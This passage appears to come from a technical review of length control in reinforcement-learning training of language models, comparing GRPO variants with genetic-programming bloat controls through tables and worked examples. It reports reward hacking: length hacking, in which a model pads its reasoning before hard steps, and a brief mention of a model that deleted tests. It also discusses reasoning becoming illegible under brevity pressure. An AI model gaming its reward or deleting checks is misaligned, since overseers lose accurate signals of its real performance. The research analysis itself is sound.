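| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 50.7 | 61.7 | 62.4 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, coding | 15.1 | 24.2 | 24.8 | 26.0 |
| Phi-4-mini, mathematics | 40.2 | 49.8 | 49.9 | 51.7 |
| Phi-4-mini, coding | 18.3 | 21.7 | 24.9 | 24.9 |

Locating the mistake worked better than using the teacher's overall verdict in three of the four cases and made no difference in the fourth. Detailed feedback isn't enough by itself. On-policy distillation compares every token with the teacher's own probabilities, but the Qwen model trained this way scored only 58.2% in mathematics with the better of two teachers.

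Cliff made responses longer. In mathematics, the Qwen model averaged 1,279 tokens after GRPO and 1,506 after Cliff. With λ = 1, the average rose to 1,959 tokens and accuracy fell from 65.7% to 64.0%. Han and colleagues attribute this to length hacking, in which the model extends the safe part of its reasoning before it reaches a difficult step. They argue that setting λ = 0 prevents length hacking because extra correct text then can't raise the total advantage of an incorrect response.

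The update depends on how the options at each position compare, as well as on the total advantage. Suppose the next step has a 30% chance of being the mistake that makes the response fail, and the advantages are +1 and −1. Taking the step immediately has an average advantage of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Writing filler first also averages 0.4 under GRPO, but under Cliff it averages 0.7 with λ = 0, because the filler comes before any mistake, and 1.0 with λ = 1. (Subtracting b lowers all the Cliff figures equally.) Cliff can therefore favour filler before a hard step even at λ = 0, whereas GRPO would be neutral.

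The teacher's instructions don't fully close this gap, because they classify repetition and gibberish as mistakes but not steps that are merely unnecessary or verbose.

Cliff also changes the credit for stopping, because it no longer penalises a failed response for continuing before its first mistake but still penalises its end token. With λ = 0 and the first mistake halfway through each failed response, Han and colleagues' formula predicts that responses will grow longer whenever correct ones are more than half as long as incorrect ones. Under GRPO, it predicts growth only when correct responses are longer than incorrect ones.

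The higher accuracy suggests that some of the added text was useful. Within about 50 training steps, the first mistake in Phi-4-mini's incorrect responses moved to roughly the halfway point, and it stayed there. If the model had kept learning to pad the text before hard steps, the mistake should have kept moving later, unless the text after it also grew.

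## Bloat controls applied to output length

Parsimony pressure, the usual remedy for bloat, replaces a program's fitness with

adjusted fitness = fitness − c × size

where higher fitness is better and the constant c, called the parsimony coefficient, sets the price of each node. A length penalty does the same to a model's reward, with tokens in place of nodes. However, GRPO then rescales the scores within each group, so even a tiny penalty can have a large effect.

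### Fixed penalties

Poli and colleagues warn that programs still bloat wildly when c is too small. When c is too large, the population converges on extremely small but useless programs. A good value depends on the problem, the operations available to programs and the run's settings.

Soule and Foster (1998), in *Effects of Code Growth and Parsimony Pressure on Populations in Genetic Programming*, showed that averages can hide this risk. Parsimony pressure often lowered average performance because "failed" populations pulled the average down, obscuring the successful ones. If half of the runs score 90 and half score 10, no run scores near the average of 50. The relationship between size and performance within a population partly indicated whether it would fail.

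Recovery may also be difficult for a failed population. Once it contains only tiny programs that perform equally badly, size and fitness no longer covary, and any length penalty favours the smallest programs.

A length penalty also favors shorter responses when every response in a group is wrong. Suppose four wrong answers have 300, 300, 500 and 500 tokens, and each token lowers the reward by 0.0001. Their rewards are −0.03 or −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.01. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the mean by this standard deviation, which gives the shorter answers an advantage of +1 and the longer ones −1. Correct and incorrect answers get the same advantages when half of a group is correct. A penalty 100 times smaller would not change these values, so weakening it doesn't stop training from discouraging long attempts at questions the model can't yet solve.

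Li and colleagues derived the general version of this problem. When a penalty is subtracted from the reward, length can drive the update even if the task reward barely differs between responses. In their experiments, such penalties lowered the task reward at every strength they tried. The Kimi k1.5 model's length penalty, which also applies to long wrong answers, made training collapse. They did not report scores for this penalty, so it is unclear whether it always fails or, like parsimony pressure, fails only in some runs.

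*Code Growth in Genetic Programming* (Soule, Foster and Dickinson, 1996) compared deleting non-functional code with penalising program size, and only the penalty kept size within bounds. With deletion, programs kept growing through functional code that never ran. Deleting closing summaries from a model's training examples could similarly allow another kind of padding, such as redundant checks.

### A coefficient that holds average size still

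Poli and McPhee derived a coefficient that adjusts to the population:

c = Cov(size, fitness) / Var(size)

With this value, size no longer covaries with adjusted fitness:

Cov(size, adjusted fitness) = Cov(size, fitness) − c × Var(size) = 0

Price's theorem implies that selection then leaves the average size unchanged in expectation. The coefficient is also the slope of the straight line that best predicts fitness from size, so the penalty removes the part of fitness that this line predicts.

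The system has to recalculate c every generation. In runs of 500 generations on a standard test problem, this held average program size near its starting value, with a little drift. A variant makes the average size follow a chosen target. Poli and colleagues show averages that rise by one node per generation, oscillate between 100 and 200 nodes, or grow freely to 250 nodes and stay there.

In the earlier example of eight responses, the covariance is 50 and the variance of length is 20,000, so c is 0.0025 per token. GRPO would then give these advantages:

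| Response | Score | Length cost | Adjusted score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 500 tokens | 1 | 1.25 | −0.25 | +1.41 |
| Correct, 700 tokens | 1 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Incorrect, 300 tokens | 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Incorrect, 500 tokens | 0 | 1.25 | −1.25 | −1.41 |

The length mass is zero, as intended, but a correct answer of 700 tokens now scores the same as an incorrect one of 300. Half of the responses no longer affect the update. If all the correct answers had 600 tokens and all the incorrect ones 400, c would be 0.005 and every response would score −2, so the model would learn nothing about correctness from that group.

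The same cancellation can happen in genetic programming, but it does less harm late in a run, when further growth adds little fitness. A language model may still need to learn to write out more intermediate steps, and a penalty that keeps output length constant can prevent this.

The coefficient is also harder to estimate for a language model. Suppose lengths are spread as in the example and half of the responses are correct, but length and correctness are unrelated. With eight responses, chance alone typically gives a coefficient of about ±0.0013, half the size of the value calculated above. With 500 programs, the error would be about 0.00016. Combining different prompts would give more data but could reverse the sign of the covariance, as in the earlier example of an easy and a hard prompt.

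A more flexible form of parsimony pressure may suit language models better. *Overfitting detection and adaptive covariant parsimony pressure for symbolic regression* (2011) describes a system that shrinks programs when they overfit and otherwise lets them grow. It detects overfitting from the correlation between fitness on training and validation data. The method reduced overfitting on two real-world datasets. A developer could similarly tighten a length penalty only when a reward model's scores diverge from new human ratings, although repairing the reward model would address the cause more directly.

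### Multiplying the reward

Li and colleagues' own method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling or GR3, divides the reward by a factor that grows with length:

rescaled reward = reward / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)

A wrong answer with a reward of zero scores zero at any length, so a group of wrong answers creates no pressure to be brief. In the eight-response example, with α = 0.33, the correct answers score 0.75 at 500 tokens and 0.68 at 700. Both scores are far above those of the incorrect answers, and the length mass falls only from 800 to 760.

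GR3 therefore does little to discourage length when correct answers tend to be longer. If there were four correct and four incorrect responses, and each group had two of 400 tokens and two of 600, the length mass would be zero without GR3 and about −40 with it. This small push toward brevity could add up over many updates.

To choose α, Li and colleagues consider a response of average length that has the best reward in its group. They pick the largest α at which this response almost always keeps a non-negative advantage. This condition can fail when every response has the best possible reward, so they leave such groups out of training.

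In one comparison, researchers trained a reasoning model for 800 steps with each of several methods. The penalty on correct answers depends on an answer's length relative to others in its group, and subtracts at most 0.01 or 0.2 from the reward. Accuracy is in percent.

| Method | AIME 2024 accuracy | Tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
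| Limit of 4,000 tokens | 32.5 | 3,419 | 86.5 | 1,438 |
| Limit of 8,000 tokens | 34.8 | 6,684 | 87.6 | 2,918 |
| Penalty on correct answers, 0.01 | 41.4 | 9,544 | 76.0 | 1,349 |
| Penalty on correct answers, 0.2 | 41.3 | 10,412 | 60.5 | 1,265 |
| GR3 | 44.0 | 8,760 | 88.7 | 2,405 |

GR3 was the most accurate method on both tests and used far fewer tokens than GRPO. Li and colleagues suggest that shorter responses concentrate the reward on the steps that matter. On a coding test, however, a 7-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower with GR3 (41.6%) than with GRPO (42.4%), though its responses averaged 7,504 tokens instead of 10,956.

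Multiplication also requires nonnegative rewards. If a failed response scored −0.25, GR3 would raise its score to −0.19 at average length and −0.15 at twice that length, so longer failures would score better.

### Size limits and token limits

The simplest control in genetic programming is a hard limit on program size or depth. Many systems enforce it by discarding an oversized child and copying one of its parents into the next generation. Under a limit of 200 nodes, a parent with 190 nodes will often have oversized children, so the system often copies it. A parent with 50 nodes is rarely copied for this reason. The population therefore fills with programs close to the limit. Depth limits produce bushy trees in which most branches reach the limit, while size limits produce stringy ones.

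Poli and colleagues recommend giving the oversized child a fitness of zero or repeating the crossover, with the same parents or new ones. Training with a verifier already resembles the first option, because truncated responses usually score zero. It doesn't replace a truncated response with a copy of an earlier one, so this cause of crowding doesn't apply. Responses can still expand into the available space for other reasons, as Ring-Zero's did when its token limit doubled.

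A score of zero discourages truncated responses only if another response to the same prompt scores higher. Resampling until a response fits would correspond to repeating the crossover, but it would also remove truncated responses from training, so the model would no longer be penalised for running out of space.

Programs also need enough room to express a solution. Poli and colleagues suggest estimating the size of the smallest possible solution and adding a margin of perhaps 50% to 200%. A single limit on response length can't provide a suitable margin for prompts of very different difficulty. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the 4,000-token limit lowered scores by less than a point on MATH-500 but by 8.5 points on the harder AIME questions. GRPO's responses to the AIME questions averaged almost 13,000 tokens, so this limit probably cut off useful work as well as padding.

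### The Tarpeian method and tie-breaking

The Tarpeian method randomly chooses some of the longer-than-average programs in each generation and sets their fitness to zero, so they can't become parents. A higher chance of being chosen limits growth more strongly. In the eight-item example, only the two 700-node programs are longer than average. If each has a 50% chance of being chosen, fitness-proportional selection raises the expected mean size from 500 to 558, compared with 600 without the method.

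This method saves time in genetic programming because a program's size can be measured before it is run, so rejected programs never have to run. With a language model, most of the computation goes into generating the response, and its length is known only afterwards. Giving a long correct answer zero reward would therefore save little computation, and it would train the model as if the answer were wrong.

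Lexicographic tie-breaking is a gentler control that compares programs by fitness and uses size only when their fitness is equal, so a smaller program never beats a fitter one. The closest counterpart for language models is to prefer the shorter of two answers that a verifier marks correct, and such ties are common.

Under GRPO, however, a length penalty meant only to break ties can become the whole training signal. If every response to an easy question is correct, a penalty of at most 0.01 produces advantages as large as those for being right or wrong. This might explain why the two penalties on correct answers in Li and colleagues' comparison shortened MATH-500 responses to nearly the same length, although one was 20 times as strong as the other. MATH-500 accuracy was far below GRPO's with both penalties, and lower with the stronger one. On AIME, where the model is wrong more often, accuracy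 hardly changed.

A length penalty on correct answers alone also does nothing to limit the length of incorrect ones. In the run from *Residual Advantage* described earlier, a correct response earned the full reward up to 8,000 tokens, after which the reward fell linearly to zero at the 12,000-token limit. Incorrect responses scored zero whatever their length. Most correct responses were too short for the penalty to affect them, while incorrect ones grew until they were close to the limit.

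Nothing in this reward discouraged longer incorrect responses, but that doesn't establish why they grew longer. As a model improves, its remaining failures may increasingly come from hard questions, which tend to get longer responses. The curves also come from a single training run, with no comparison run that penalised incorrect responses for length.

### Selecting short successes and long failures

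A developer can also influence length without changing the reward, by choosing which responses to train on. *QLPO* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generates 16 responses to each prompt and keeps eight, with about the same share of correct responses as in the original 16. It favours the shorter half of the correct responses and the longer half of the incorrect ones.

If QLPO chose four of the eight responses in the earlier example, it would keep the two correct and two incorrect 500-token responses. The length mass would be zero, while correct responses would still have an advantage of +1 and incorrect ones −1. Unlike the covariant penalty, this selection removes the push toward longer output without weakening the signal for correctness. But it discards both correct 700-token responses, so a model could be slow to learn a longer method that works on harder questions.

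Choosing the four shortest responses regardless of correctness would be less effective. It would keep both incorrect responses of 300 tokens and two of the four with 500. Most likely, one of those two would be correct, giving a length mass of +231. Three of the four chosen responses would then be incorrect, and the correct one would be longer than their average, so the update would still favour longer output.

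Chen and colleagues found that responses grew longer under this kind of selection when they trained Qwen2.5-32B with an earlier method, GFPO. They point out that keeping only the shortest responses changes the mix of correct and incorrect ones, and they also blame the average advantage per token. This average can be negative if incorrect responses supply most of the tokens in the selected group, and they argue that the update then drives the model away from short responses altogether.

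The average advantage per token has the same sign as the length mass, so by Han and colleagues' account a negative value should make responses shorter, not longer. Their reading is correct for a policy that is equally likely to stop at every token. Chen and colleagues' explanation could still hold in a real model if short responses share a style that the update suppresses. Recording the lengths of correct and incorrect responses in the selected groups would help decide between this explanation and the one in the eight-response example.

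QLPO itself worked well on five models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Across five tests, responses were 12% to 68% shorter than with GRPO, while accuracy changed by −1.5 to +3.0 percentage points. In one of the largest reductions, DeepScaleR-1.5B's responses to olympiad problems fell from 17,138 tokens to 6,621, and its accuracy fell from 50.7% to 50.0%. In these comparisons, GRPO had only eight responses per prompt, while QLPO had 16 to choose from.

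### Length control with graded rewards

Open-ended tasks have no clear line between correct and incorrect answers, and small differences in reward may reflect real differences in quality. Suppose one response scores 0.80 with 600 tokens and another scores 0.76 with 400. With α = 0.33, GR3 changes these scores to 0.57 and 0.60, so training would discourage the better response.

In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) applied GR3 to stored groups of responses. They found that it reversed the sign of 11.73% of the advantages when rewards were graded, and 0.30% when they converted the same rewards to two levels.

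Their own method, QGLAS, calculates advantages from quality alone. It then adds a bonus to responses that have a positive advantage and are shorter than the average positive-advantage response. The bonus is larger when the positive-advantage responses are close in quality, and it never changes the sign of an advantage. This is a softer version of lexicographic tie-breaking that works even when exact ties are rare.

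The next table compares QGLAS with GR3 and GRLC, a method from Nvidia that adds length terms to the reward. All figures are relative to reinforcement learning without length control. The last column gives the share of that training's improvement over the base model that each method retained.

| Model | Method | Reduction in length | Quality gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | GR3 | 32.9% | 75.5% |
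| Qwen3-4B | GRLC | 31.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | QGLAS | 32.4% | 102.0% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | GR3 | 33.6% | 70.2% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | GRLC | 31.5% | 68.3% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | QGLAS | 31.9% | 98.4% |

Li and colleagues had reported much better results for GR3 on chat tasks. Their Qwen3-8B model scored 92.8 on Arena-Hard with 1,178 tokens per response, compared with 90.6 and 2,343 tokens under GRPO. Li's group turned off the model's reasoning stage, while Weng and colleagues counted reasoning tokens and used different tests. Each group also tested its own method against a rival's, so an independent comparison would be useful.

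The averages also hide a loss in instruction following that occurred both with and without QGLAS. GLM-4.7-Flash's score on IFBench, which tests this skill, fell from 53.0 to 40.1 after training without length control and to 39.0 with QGLAS, but large gains in creative writing and on difficult chat prompts outweighed the loss in the average. QGLAS also relies on the reward model's scores to identify good responses, so if the reward model overrates long answers, training will still favour them.

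### Brevity and readable reasoning

A length penalty gives the same credit for every token saved. A model can save tokens by dropping a pointless check, which makes its reasoning easier to follow. It can also shorten "17 is prime and doesn't divide 40, so they share no factor" to "17∤40, gcd 1", which many readers would find harder to follow. Researchers disagree about which effect matters more.

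Li and colleagues expect shorter output to make models easier to interpret. A reader has less text to check and is less likely to miss the decisive step among repetitions. A length penalty also discourages neutral filler, including gibberish. Reasoning can still be unreadable when length is unrestricted, as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's illegible passages.

The opposing argument is that a correctness reward reinforces reasoning the model can use, whether or not a person can read it. Bare numbers and symbols were enough for the multiplication tasks described earlier, and OpenAI's test-deleting model dropped small words, perhaps because of its token limit. Under strong pressure to be brief, a model could also learn to stop writing down steps it can do internally. Li and colleagues themselves advise developers to watch for excessive shortening in safety-critical work, where people may need the full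 reasoning to verify an answer.

Both effects can occur in the same model. A mild penalty may remove mostly repetition, while a stronger one starts to remove explanation. Token counts and accuracy can't show where that change happens. A better test would be to train the same model with several penalty strengths and ask people to find planted errors in its reasoning. If they found more errors as the reasoning got shorter, the penalty would be removing clutter, and if they found fewer, it would be removing information they needed.
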